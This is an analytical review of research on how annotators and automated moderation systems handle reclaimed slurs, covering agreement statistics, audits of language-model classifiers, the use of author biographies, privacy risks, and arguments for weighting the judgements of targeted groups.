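| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the author is in-group, is this pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Whom is the slur aimed at? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
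| What is the main context, such as sarcasm or a quotation? | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Is there a second context? (optional) | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| If the author is in-group, should a moderation model report the post as hate speech? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| If the author is out-group, should it? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

The study's threshold for high agreement is an alpha of 0.80, and every value here is well below it. All the annotators of a slur chose the same answer about reclamation for only 3% to 7% of posts, almost always "neither". Merging pride and insular reclamation into one category hardly raised alpha, so telling them apart was not the main difficulty.

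Some of the disagreement came from different background knowledge. One post mocked women who "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who released an album called *Lemonade*, while another thought it was nonsense. The annotators also had trouble with literal uses of offensive words, such as the B-word for a female dog and the F-slur for a cigarette.

### What the interviews add

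Chance and colleagues interviewed seven of the annotators, and the interviews suggest that some of the disagreement reflected real differences of view. One trans annotator did not reclaim the F-word because they associated it with cisgender gay men and so considered it out-group language for themselves. A researcher who treated "LGBTQIA+" as one group would have recorded this annotator as in-group. Another annotator thought derogatory intent mattered more than the particular word, and that any word could do harm if someone used it with that intent.

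Upbringing mattered too. Both people interviewed about the B-word first knew it as a misogynistic insult and later met friendlier uses through college, social media and other communities. One said that the word upholds patriarchal norms more openly in several countries outside the United States. Both people interviewed about the N-word thought that only Black people should use it, but one added that an in-group speaker could still use it to demean someone of a lower class.

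Chance and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a defining feature of how communities interpret reclaimed slurs and should not count as error. The interviews support this for some posts, but some of the disagreement may still have come from guessing. Having the annotators label some posts twice would have helped identify guesses, because a person with a settled view should give the same answer again. The study also had no out-group annotators, so it shows that in-group annotators disagreed, but not whether they understood the posts better or agreed with each other more than outsiders would have.

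### The assumed author and Perspective API

Although they often disagreed about individual posts, the annotators were much less willing to report posts when they assumed that the author was in-group. The table gives the share of answers in favour of reporting and the average distance from Perspective API's scores for identity attacks:

| | Would report, in-group author | Would report, out-group author | Distance, in-group author | Distance, out-group author |
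|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-word | 29% | 56% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| B-word | 41% | 56% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| N-word | 24% | 54% | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Changing the assumed author of the N-word posts shifted the reporting rate by 30 percentage points, three times the group shift in the earlier example. The same annotators answered both questions about each post, one after the other, which may have encouraged them to give different answers. Even for out-group authors, more than 40% of the answers were against reporting, perhaps because some posts quoted or discussed the word.

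The researchers measured the distance for a post as the absolute difference between the share of annotators who would report it and Perspective API's score. Suppose one of six annotators (0.17) would report a post by an in-group author, and Perspective API scores it 0.80. The distance is 0.63. If five of the six (0.83) would report the same post from an outsider, the distance is 0.03. For one real post, "this [slur] DOUBLED DOWN????", Perspective API's score was 0.73 higher than the share of annotators who would report it if the author were in-group.

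Perspective API gives each post only one score, so it could not match both sets of answers. Its scores for posts containing the N-word were much closer to the annotators' judgements of out-group authors, and none was below 0.40. The B-word was the exception, with scores slightly closer to the judgements of in-group authors. These distances treat the scores as probabilities, which is doubtful given how Jigsaw normalised them. They also depend on how the annotators' answers are aggregated. When the researchers used a majority vote instead of the share, the corresponding figure for in-group authors of N-word posts rose to 0.74.

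Perspective API's low distance of 0.14 for out-group authors does not show that it could tell which N-word posts were hateful. The annotators agreed no better than chance about which of these posts to report, so for most posts the share of annotators in favour of reporting was probably near the overall 54%. By a rough calculation, giving every post a score of 0.54 would have produced an average distance of about 0.15.

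The sample is very small and unusual. Chance and colleagues recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning, so the annotators were probably more educated and more familiar with moderation than most members of their communities. Some spoke English as a second language. The researchers say they did not aim for a representative sample and do not claim that the results generalise.

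The paper is also inconsistent about how many people labelled each slur. One passage gives six annotators for the F-word and nine for the B-word, but the description of recruitment reverses these numbers. Both give six for the N-word. The results match nine for the B-word, since they include 900 possible answers to each question about it. About 12% of the answers for that slur are missing, partly because some annotators had difficulty with particular posts. A later audit of moderation systems reuses the corpus, so it has the same limits.

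### What a group average can stand for

A group's average label for a post estimates the share of its members who would object, if there are enough annotators and they are typical of the group. With six annotators and an evenly divided group, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.20. An estimate within 0.10 of the true share 95% of the time requires about 96 people. Reliably detecting that 50% of one group and 40% of another object to a particular post requires nearly 400 people from each. Averaging over many posts makes differences easier to detect, but it does not make six annotators more typical of their group.

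A group's average judgement and the judgement of any one member are equally poor guides to each other. In the earlier example, replacing a random annotator with a member of the group raises the chance of an objection only from 40% to 50%. A developer who adds one Black annotator to a panel gets that person's judgement, which may be valuable for other reasons, but not the judgement of Black people in general.

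An average can also combine answers that should stay separate. If half of a group objects to a post, the members may all be unsure, or two subgroups may hold firm and opposite views, as cisgender gay men and trans people might about the F-word. The annotators of the N-word posts would report 24% of them when the author is in-group and 54% when the author is out-group. A dataset that left out the author might record about 39%, the midpoint, which doesn't match their judgement of posts by either kind of author.

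## Do moderation systems recognise in-group speech, and does telling them about the speaker help?

If the correct label for a post depends on whether its author belongs to the target group, a system given only the text must mislabel some posts. Researchers have measured how often this happens to posts by members of the target group, and have tried to correct it by giving systems information about the author.

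### Drag queens and white nationalists

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) argued in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens* that automated scoring ignores the social purpose of mock impoliteness. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, cite the study's finding that Perspective API rated tweets by contestants on the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race* as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists.

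The comparison does not give an error rate. White nationalists can write politely, so a low score for a courteous racist tweet may accurately measure its rudeness. The drag queens' high scores are harder to defend, because friends who enjoy the banter have no reason to leave the conversation.

Dias Oliva and colleagues listed ten harmless tweets that Perspective API had wrongly flagged and ten politely worded hateful ones that it had missed. The web page *Existing 'toxicity' metrics and content moderators* describes a later test of the main toxicity models on these 20 examples, which found some improvement. Prompting with a definition of hate speech that accounts for systemic discrimination gave roughly 70% to 80% accuracy. However, the list consists of Perspective API's mistakes, so almost any other system would look better on it. With only 20 examples, a score of 75% is also compatible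 with a true accuracy anywhere from about 53% to 89%.

### Reclaimed slurs from gender-queer authors

Dorn and colleagues designed a more controlled test. They started with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people who listed non-binary pronouns in their Twitter profiles, and picked tweets that seemed to use a slur harmlessly but that the classifier Detoxify rated highly toxic. They removed the slurs to make 109 templates, such as "intergenerational [slur] friendships are soooo important", into which they inserted eight terms for LGBTQ people.

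Six gender-queer annotators, two for each sentence, judged whether the sentence would be harmful if written by an in-group author and if written by an outsider. They marked 15.5% of the sentences as harmful from an in-group author and 82.4% as harmful from an outsider.

The instructions produced part of this gap. They listed eleven ways for a post to be harmful, and nine of them, including attacking or negatively stereotyping a minority, applied only to out-group authors. A gay man's contemptuous remark about gay men could count as harmful only if it made someone reasonably fear injury or defended an oppressive system. The annotators still distinguished between posts by the same kind of author. They were more likely to object to an in-group author who used the slur to label somebody else, and less likely to object to an outsider who quoted or discussed the word.

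The researchers then asked three language models to find the harmful posts. The models received the definition of harm alone, the definition with a sentence stating whether the author was in-group, or both of these with four worked examples. The F1 scores for posts by in-group authors were:

| | Definition only | With author's membership | With membership and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
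| Llama 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Mistral | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Telling the models that the author was in-group helped only GPT-3.5. The worked examples, which explained why a post was or was not harmful, improved GPT-3.5 by about the same amount again and Llama 2 by much more. By a rough calculation from the published figures, Llama 2 flagged about 70% of the harmless in-group posts when it had only the definition and about 21% when it also had the examples. However, it also missed 22% of the harmful ones, up from 10%. Mistral flagged so few posts that it missed 72% of the harmful ones.

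Two of the models also did better when told that the author was an outsider. GPT-3.5's F1 score on posts by outsiders rose from 0.72 to 0.81 and Llama 2's from 0.65 to 0.80, mainly because they caught more of the harmful posts. GPT-3.5 improved just as much when told that an author was in-group, but Llama 2 improved only on posts by outsiders.

A rule that allowed every in-group post would have been right about 84% of the time, compared with about 31% for GPT-3.5 given only the definition and about 78% for Llama 2 given the examples. The rule couldn't replace a moderator, because it would miss every harmful in-group post, but it shows how much accuracy the models lost by reacting to the slur. When the models were given only the definition, the choice of slur accounted for at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, but at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels.

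### When the wording reveals the author

Some of the posts contained evidence that the author was in-group, such as "some of us" after a slur. Dorn and colleagues report that the models did worst on these posts, with no F1 score above 0.24, and conclude that the models cannot use such clues. That conclusion is doubtful because the published recall figures are consistent with only about 15 of the 464 posts being harmful. With so few harmful posts, even a few false alarms produce a low F1 score.

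The false-alarm rates, however, suggest that all three models became more lenient when the wording showed that the author belonged to the group, though they remained far too strict. With only the definition, GPT-3.5 flagged between 50% and 60% of the harmless posts with clear in-group wording, compared with about 80% of harmless posts overall. Llama 2 and Mistral also flagged a smaller share of the posts with such wording.

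These rates would not apply to an ordinary social media feed. Detoxify had rated every original tweet highly toxic, and many of the finished sentences contained a slur that the tweet's author had not used. Dorn and colleagues also removed 88 sentences that one annotator judged harmful and the other judged harmless, so the test leaves out some of the cases that people find hardest.

### Eight possible successors to Perspective API

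With Perspective API about to close, Chance and Chang tested systems that platforms might use in its place. They chose four moderation systems and a related general-purpose model for each:

| Moderation system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Omni-Moderation | GPT-4o |
| Google's ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 |
| Meta's LlamaGuard 3 | Llama 3.1 |
| The Allen Institute's WildGuard | WildChat |

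An earlier audit by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) was much larger, with five million queries to five commercial services, but it used general hate-speech datasets. Chance and Chang used the 300 posts in the IYKYK corpus, labelled by members of the communities that reclaimed the slurs. They merged pride and insular reclamation into one category and treated the majority label as correct. Some systems classified the slur in each post as reclaimed or derogatory. For the others, Chance and Chang converted the system's usual output into one of those labels.

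Across the three slurs, Cohen's kappa between each system and the majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the B-word. For the N-word, every system except Llama 3.1 did slightly worse than chance, and Llama 3.1 reached only 0.04. Moderation systems did not consistently do better or worse than general-purpose models.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Its overall accuracy of 37% implies that it flagged about nine in ten of the derogatory posts, so it was, if anything, more likely to flag a reclaimed slur than a derogatory one. LlamaGuard 3 mostly assigned both kinds of post to the same category, hate, although its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people, which a friendly use of a slur should not do.

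### A policy amendment for ShieldGemma

Chance and Chang also amended ShieldGemma's written policy so that reclaimed language did not count as a violation. The model's F1 score for identifying reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest overall improvement in the audit. On average, the estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

Chance and Chang describe this fall as uniform and say it did not help the model tell the two uses apart. Their figures suggest that it helped a little, since the gap between the averages grew by 0.07. But much of the gain came from flagging fewer posts of both kinds, which also increases the risk of missing real abuse. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so a system that called every post reclaimed would have had an F1 score of 0.74, higher than ShieldGemma's after the amendment.

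The researchers gave a longer prompt to the models that could write explanations. In it, they defined reclaimed and derogatory use and told the models to assume that the author belonged to the community that had reclaimed the word. GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 improved, but Llama 3.1 and WildChat got worse. Because the prompt changed both the definitions and the assumed speaker, the audit cannot separate their effects.

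The models' explanations changed more consistently than their decisions. Without the longer prompt, the explanations mentioned affection or playfulness for reclaimed uses of the B-word, and LGBTQ identity for reclaimed uses of the F-word. With the longer prompt, they repeated terms from its definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", for all three slurs. "Reclamatory", another word from the prompt, became one of the most distinctive words in explanations of why a post was derogatory. A moderator could easily mistake this repetition for careful application of the policy.

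### Low agreement with uncertain labels

The annotators' disagreement limits what the audit can show. They agreed little better than chance about which uses were reclaimed, especially for the N-word and the F-word. By a rough calculation, another community member labelling the same posts would have an expected kappa with the majority of only about 0.1 for the N-word and 0.3 for the B-word. A system could therefore score near zero on the N-word and still understand the posts almost as well as a typical annotator.

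Disagreement may also explain part of the difference between slurs. Chance and Chang suggest that the systems may serve Black users worst because of biases in their data and design, but acknowledge that the audit cannot establish the cause. Their best evidence that does not depend on the annotators' labels is that the models' explanations mentioned LGBTQ people and women without prompting, but seldom named the Black community for reclaimed uses of the N-word until the prompt referred to in-group authors.

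The annotators were also told to assume that the author was in-group, but the models' basic prompt did not mention the author. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard could not take the longer prompt, so when they flagged a post that the annotators called reclaimed, they were judging it without the annotators' assumption about the author.

WildGuard's result is especially hard to interpret because its developers built it to check chatbot requests and replies, not social media posts. Chance and Chang say their results do not show that any system fails at its intended job. They still consider the test useful because platforms increasingly reuse such systems for other purposes. The WildGuard result is a good reason not to use that system to moderate reclaimed slurs, but it is weak evidence about language models in general.

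All eight systems are also well behind today's best. Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang*, tested more recent models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three open-weight ones) on queer slang and found little difference between them. Claude defined 70% of terms correctly in a sample of 50 answers when given only the word, and all of them in another 50 when it also had an example sentence and was told the term was queer slang. Without that help, models tended to give the everyday meaning of words like "bear".

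Claude may have had an advantage, because a memorisation test suggested it had already seen about 60% of the sentences. More importantly, Denitto and Savoldi removed harmful sentences from the dataset, so the models never had to distinguish affectionate from hostile use. Davidson's experiments, which found persistent demographic biases, resemble moderation more closely.

### Adding the author's biography

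Chance and Chang told some models to assume an in-group author, but a real platform would have to find out who the author is. One obvious source is the short biography on a user's profile. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition that tested the use of these biographies at EVALITA, an Italian evaluation campaign for language technology. Nineteen teams built systems to detect reclaimed terms in 4,983 posts about LGBTQ topics. They could submit systems that used only the text and, for Italian and Spanish posts, systems that also used the author's biography. The English source data had no biographies.

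Five native speakers labelled each post, and the organisers tried to balance the annotators by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ. The majority answer became the label. Systems received a macro F1 score, the average of their F1 scores for reclaimed and non-reclaimed posts:

| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Reclaimed posts | 346 | 221 | 147 |
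| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Best score, text only | 0.898 | 0.778 | 0.642 |
| Best score, with biography | 0.902 | 0.738 | none |

Biographies made almost no difference to the typical system, although Ferrando and colleagues expected them to help because reclamation depends heavily on the writer's identity. Counting the organisers' own baselines, 24 systems had scores with and without biographies, and 15 of them did worse with biographies. The median change was a loss of less than 0.01, the largest gain was 0.034, and the largest loss was 0.155.

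Even the gains may be partly luck, since one team's score typically varied by about 0.03 when it retrained the same Italian model with different random starting values. Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza (2026), in *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE*, also got inconsistent results from one simple method. Biographies raised its average score from 0.885 to 0.904 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains and tests on different parts of the data. But biographies lowered the score from 0.957 to 0.902 on a separate set of 218 posts, and from 0.896 to 0.883 in the official test.

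### Why the biographies added so little

Many biographies say nothing about group membership. One Spanish speaker who used a slur in a reclaimed way described himself only as an architect in Popayán, Colombia. Another wrote that people call her a feminist, a leftist and a [slur], which is much more informative. About 8% of the Italian posts in the training data had no biography. Most teams joined the biography to the post, and two of the teams with the largest losses thought irrelevant text had interfered with classification. Crescenzi and colleagues also found quotations, hashtags and political statements that had nothing to do with reclamation.

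In Italian, the wording of a post often indicated whether it was reclaimed, so the speaker's biography added little. Some variants of an Italian slur for gay men, spelled with two letters swapped, appeared only in reclaimed posts in the test data. "Trans" appeared in 451 posts that were not reclaimed and in only five that were. A simple model by Crescenzi and colleagues, which weights words and short strings of letters by how often they occur, therefore came second among the text-only Italian systems.

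The selection of posts probably strengthened these patterns. The organisers searched for terms related to homosexuality and then favoured posts with words such as "pride" and "rainbow". They warn that systems may have learned these surface cues. Biographies might be more useful for posts with fewer clues, although a vague one would still reveal nothing.

Crescenzi and colleagues examined 20 posts that their text-only model had misclassified. In five, the author was quoting a homophobic slur to criticise or mock its use, and four made sense only as part of a conversation. For those four, adding the previous message to the model's input might have helped more than adding the author's sexual orientation.

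The labels had problems too, especially in English. In one post, the author said that they used a slur for trans people only when talking about working on their cars, because trans people are too fabulous to have their descriptions abbreviated. The official label was "reclaimed", although the author was apparently using the word to mean a car's transmission. "Not reclaimed" did not mean hateful either, so even a system that labelled every MultiPRIDE post correctly would not identify which posts to remove. Crescenzi and colleagues cite a "not reclaimed" post that said trans people are human beings and not an ideology.

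### A model that infers community membership

Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to extract something more useful from biographies than the raw text. They assumed that LGBTQ people are more likely than others to use certain slurs in a reclaimed way, and that biographies often contain evidence that a person is LGBTQ.

The team trained their system in three stages. First, they used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to label whether each post and its author's biography suggested membership of the LGBTQ community or solidarity with it. It labelled about 40% of the posts in both languages positive. Next, the team trained a smaller model, the user encoder, to reproduce these labels. Finally, they combined the user encoder with a text encoder trained to detect reclamation.

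Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers. For every position in the list, the combined system calculates a weight, g, between 0 and 1:

combined value = g × text encoder's value + (1 − g) × user encoder's value

The system calculates the weights separately for each post. Ideally, it would rely more on the user encoder when a biography is informative and more on the text encoder when the biography says only "Music lover".

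In Tedeschini and Fasulo's own tests, the combined system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a single encoder. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only five training runs of each approach, a modest loss could have gone undetected, so they go too far in calling the two statistically equivalent. In the official test, their better Italian entry scored 0.856, well below the organisers' baseline of 0.898. Their better Spanish entry almost matched the Spanish baseline.

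The inferred signal has two weaknesses as evidence about the speaker. It combines group membership with solidarity, so a straight ally and a gay man could receive the same label, although many theories of reclamation treat them differently. It also depends partly on the post. If DeepSeek inferred that the author was LGBTQ because a slur sounded friendly, the system could then use that inference as evidence that the slur was friendly. Tedeschini and Fasulo tried using biographies alone, which would have avoided this circularity, but performance fell.

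### Privacy and outing

Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge that profiling users raises problems of privacy, consent, stereotyping and misclassification. They used the inferred labels only for training, did not report results for individual users, and do not claim to identify anyone's orientation. A platform would find it harder to avoid singling out individuals, because using such labels to moderate posts would mean applying a guess about the author to a particular person's account.

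In the European Union, such a guess could be unlawful. The General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin or concern their sexual orientation. Exceptions include explicit consent and information that the person has manifestly made public. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the protection also covers data that reveal sexual orientation only indirectly, such as the name of a spouse or partner. A platform might be able to rely on a biography that says "gay man", but it would have a much weaker case for using a probability inferred from someone's jokes and writing style.

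Despite the law, a stored estimate of group membership could still reach an employer, a hacker or a government that punishes homosexuality. *The Impact of Generative Conversational Artificial Intelligence on the Lesbian, Gay, Bisexual, Transgender, and Queer Community*, a scoping review, notes that LGBTQ people may worry about this kind of exploitation. A wrong estimate can be as dangerous as a correct one, because whoever obtains it may believe it.

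Moderation decisions could also out people without any data leak. Suppose a platform leaves a homophobic slur up only when it classifies the author as gay. Anyone who knows the rule can infer that classification from seeing the post still up. An appeal would create a similar problem if the author had to prove membership in the group to get a post restored.

Inferring race carries comparable risks and is also unreliable. The dialect estimate that Sap and colleagues showed to annotators only weakly indicated whether an author was Black. A platform that used such an estimate would misclassify many Black users who write in standard English, as well as other people who use features of African American English.

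### False claims and missing information

If platforms asked users to state their group membership, they would not have to infer it secretly, but some people would lie. Suppose a platform allows reclaimed slurs only from accounts that claim membership. Of 1,000 posts that contain a slur, members of the target group wrote 200 and outsiders wrote 800. If 60% of the members' posts come from accounts that disclose their membership, the platform will recognise 120 of the 200. If only 5% of the outsiders' posts come from accounts that falsely claim membership, outsiders will have written 40 of the 160 posts from accounts that claim membership, or a quarter.

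Outsiders would have more reason to lie once they learned about the rule. If the share of false claims rose to 15%, posts by impostors would be as common as posts by members who had disclosed their identity. A platform could demand proof, but few people can prove their sexual orientation, and storing that proof would be even more sensitive than storing guesses about it.

In the same example, the rule would treat 80 posts by genuine members as posts by outsiders because their authors had disclosed nothing. Some of those authors may have good reason not to disclose their identity, such as a hostile family or employer. A rule meant to protect in-group speech would therefore work worst for members who are already at risk. Treating silence as neutral would be fairer, but the system would have only the text to judge by.

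Truthful disclosure would not settle every case either. The gender-queer annotators considered 15.5% of the posts harmful even from an in-group author, despite a definition that favoured such authors. A platform could reasonably treat an author's group membership as evidence that a post is friendly, but not as permission to use a slur against anyone.

Chance and Chang suggest automating only the decisions that do not depend on the speaker's identity, and sending the rest to human reviewers. A reviewer could look at the earlier messages and the recipient's reply without recording anyone's identity. Human review would be slow and expensive on a large platform, however. The reviewer might also still need to ask the author what the post meant, and a truthful answer might reveal something the author had left out of their biography.

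## Should the targeted group's judgement count for more?

A reviewer who knows who wrote a post, and to whom, still needs a standard for deciding whether it is harmful. Developers usually take that standard from annotators. They could include members of the targeted group and count every vote equally, or they could give those members' votes extra weight, so that two of them might outvote three other annotators.

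People who want in-group judgement to count for more often combine several reasons. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), for instance, defends relying on members of the target group because they are the people most affected and probably have the most relevant experience. Those are two separate arguments, and there are at least two others. They do not all support the same arrangement:

| Argument | Premises | What it supports |
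|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Whether a text harms a group depends partly on things outsiders often miss. Members are more likely to know them. | Extra weight for annotators who know more |
| Harm-based | People should have influence in proportion to what they have at stake. Members bear most of the harm. | Extra weight in choosing a policy |
| Democratic | People who must obey a rule should help to set it. Members are among those people. | Inclusion on equal terms |
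| Validity | A label should measure what its name promises. A label for harm to a group fails if the group does not recognise the harm. | Anything from inclusion to sole authority, depending on how developers define harm |

### What members know

The epistemic argument draws on standpoint theory, which holds that people's social position affects what they are likely to know. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, gives the example that someone who wants to find out whether a philosophy department is sexist will probably learn more from a woman who works there than from a man. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, attributes the advantage partly to the fact that people who face oppression see more evidence of it. They may also become better at interpreting what they see, because they have more reason to get it right.

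Outsiders may be least alert to attacks on groups they look down on. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports that novice annotators applied more hate-speech labels to posts mentioning a group if they considered the group competent. Applying more labels does not necessarily make annotators more accurate, but the result is consistent with the worry that outsiders overlook some hostility.

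If members of the targeted group are more accurate than outsiders, their votes should count for more. Suppose members judge 80% of posts correctly and outsiders 65%, their mistakes are independent, and a post is as likely to be harmful as harmless. The voting rule most likely to reach the right answer then gives each person a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is that person's accuracy. A member gets 1.39 and an outsider 0.62, so one member should outweigh two outsiders but not three.

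The same formula gives an outsider who is right 80% of the time as much weight as a member. Group membership matters here only as a sign of knowledge, and Tilton and Toole both accept that it is an imperfect one. They distinguish a social position, which people simply have, from a standpoint, a critical understanding of how oppression works. Toole compares achieving a standpoint to the training that makes someone a doctor or a mechanic. Some members never achieve a standpoint, and some outsiders do. Tilton adds that treating outsiders' ignorance as inescapable gives them an excuse not to learn. A developer who accepts this argument should therefore test what annotators know as well as ask which group they belong to.

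People may also disbelieve members of the targeted group for bad reasons. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, uses that term for cases in which prejudice about a speaker's identity leads a hearer to give the speaker too little credibility. Her main example is Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man whom an all-white jury convicts of rape although the evidence clears him. A developer who dismissed Black annotators' labels as oversensitive would be making a similar mistake. But Fricker holds that hearers should match credibility to the evidence, so her argument supports correcting unfair distrust of members' judgement, not giving that judgement extra weight.

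Members' labels can also be discounted without anyone being prejudiced. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, point out that researchers confuse two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but the average may reflect prejudice. If a developer's quality filter removes such annotators automatically, Fricker would probably call it an innocent error rather than an injustice, but the dataset would still lose what those annotators knew.

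### Who bears the harm

*Public Response to Racist Speech* (Matsuda, 1989) describes a Japanese-American professor who arrives in an Australian city and finds posters reading "Asians Out or Racial War". She takes care to use her most educated accent with shop assistants and taxi drivers, and decides not to complain when someone overcharges her. An outsider could recognise the posters as hateful without having to change how they speak or shop.

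In political philosophy, Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it, so a group with much more at stake should have more power. They endorse equal votes in national elections because citizens' stakes are roughly equal. Strong feelings alone do not justify more power, so an annotator could not claim extra weight just for being angrier than the others. Even people who accept the general idea disagree about how to turn stakes into votes. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion and defend one based on personal autonomy.

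People with more at stake in a decision should have more say in it, but having more at stake does not make them better at judging the facts. A patient has more at stake in a diagnosis than the doctor does. That entitles the patient to choose the treatment, but not to overrule the doctor about what the X-ray shows. Likewise, people who receive many threats have a strong claim to influence what a platform does about threats, whether or not they are better at recognising them.

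A platform can take the targeted group's stakes into account without changing any labels. If missing a threat is four times as bad as removing a harmless post, the platform should remove any post with more than a 20% probability of being a threat. But members of a group that has reclaimed a slur also suffer when a platform deletes their conversations. They have more at stake in both kinds of error, so their higher stakes do not always favour removal.

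### Who has to obey the rule

The democratic argument starts from the all-affected principle in political theory. In the words of *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), "I should want to have a say in decisions that significantly affect my life." A platform's rules bind all its users, so if being bound gives people a say, members of the target group have the same claim as everyone else. The view that their claim is stronger because the rules affect them more belongs to the harm-based argument.

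Equal inclusion is still hard to achieve with small random panels, which often include no members of a minority group. A developer could recruit enough members of the group to place some on every panel, then weight their votes down to the group's share of the population, as pollsters do with groups they oversample.

Labelling is also a poor substitute for voting on a rule. Fleisig and colleagues cite experiments by Balagopalan and colleagues in which people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. Annotators who don't know that a platform will delete the posts they mark as toxic haven't said whether those posts should be deleted. A platform would have to ask people about the rule itself to satisfy the democratic argument.

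### What the label is supposed to measure

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) treats labelling as a kind of measurement. A measurement is reliable if repeated attempts agree, and valid if it captures the intended property. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid. Annotators could similarly reach perfect agreement, a Krippendorff's alpha of 1, while all missing the same insult.

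How much the target group's judgement should count depends on how the harm is defined. If a label means "most members of this group would find the post demeaning", the developer wants to measure members' reactions, which outsiders can only predict. Members should then have sole authority, in the sense that a representative survey of them would settle whether the label applies.

If the label means "this post makes readers think less of the group", it can be correct even when members don't recognise the harm. A landlord might read a series of such posts and stop renting to members, who never see the posts or learn why he turned them away. Toole also notes that oppressed people sometimes accept the ideas used to justify their oppression, so even members who have read a post may not recognise the harm it does. Members' judgements are still useful evidence here, but a study of readers' attitudes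 would be better.

Labels such as "toxic" or "hateful" are often used without a precise definition. In those cases, the validity argument gives developers a reason to specify whose harm they mean, and what kind, before they choose annotators.

### The case against polling feelings

In *Subjective Isms*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue that researchers confuse hate with offence. By "isms" they mean racism, sexism and other forms of prejudice, stereotyping or discrimination based on a personal characteristic. They start from the claim that stereotypes are collective. A stereotype about women is a belief that circulates through a society rather than one person's odd idea, and researchers can catalogue it whether or not they share it. Whether a statement relies on such a stereotype is therefore a fact about the culture and period in which someone makes it.

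Offence, by contrast, is a feeling of outrage or disgust that only the person who has it can report. What offends people depends on what matters to them. For example, Americans are more likely than Europeans to take offence at the burning of an American flag.

Hate and offence therefore do not always occur together. "Women need to be protected" expresses a stereotype, but many readers of both sexes may take it as kind. A burning flag may outrage people without demeaning anyone for their race or sex. If researchers ask annotators whether a post offends them and record the answers as hate speech, they have measured offence instead of hate. If they also treat every answer as equally valid, they give a person who denies that racism exists as much say as anyone else in what is racist.

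Cercas Curry and colleagues conclude that individual differences do not affect whether a statement is an ism. They say annotators disagree partly because statements offend them to different degrees and partly because some cannot recognise the ism. Others may recognise it but refuse to say so, perhaps because they agree with the statement and do not want to think of themselves as racist.

They recommend that researchers:

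- label isms and offence separately
- recruit annotators with lived experience of the ism in question
- let annotators say when they lack the experience to judge a post

If a minority with relevant experience disagrees with a majority without it, researchers should not give the two answers equal weight. The paper is therefore an objection to polling people's feelings, but it supports the argument for giving extra weight to members of the targeted group because of what they know.

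Cercas Curry and colleagues take that argument too far in one respect. They say that annotators are largely competent only within their own lived experience, regardless of training, and cite the philosopher Sandra Harding's 1991 book on standpoint theory. Tilton points out that Harding explicitly denies in that book that people must belong to a marginalised group to achieve its standpoint.

It is harder to decide what the social norm is when people in the same society dispute it. Cercas Curry and colleagues accept that the boundaries of isms are fuzzy, and that researchers may be unable to find annotators who can recognise every case, or even to say what qualifications those annotators would need. They want the affected communities to help negotiate the boundaries. So annotators can look for obvious stereotypes, which exist independently of their reactions, but people's judgements help to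 decide where the boundary lies for borderline posts.

### How perspectivists answer

Perspectivists do not all believe that every annotator is right. Basile and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which researchers collect many opinions and then reduce them to one label, from a strong version, in which they keep all the labels for training and testing. Sirotkina connects the weak version with the assumption that a correct answer exists and some annotators come closer to it than others. Cercas Curry and colleagues could accept that assumption, but they disagree with strong perspectivists who think that several answers about whether a post is racist can be equally valid.

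Fleisig and colleagues reply that researchers can preserve disagreement and still set limits on it. An annotator may reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Researchers could likewise accept different answers about an ambiguous joke while rejecting the claim that a call to attack a minority is harmless. Fleisig and colleagues want researchers to state such limits openly, because nobody can challenge a limit that is hidden in a majority vote.

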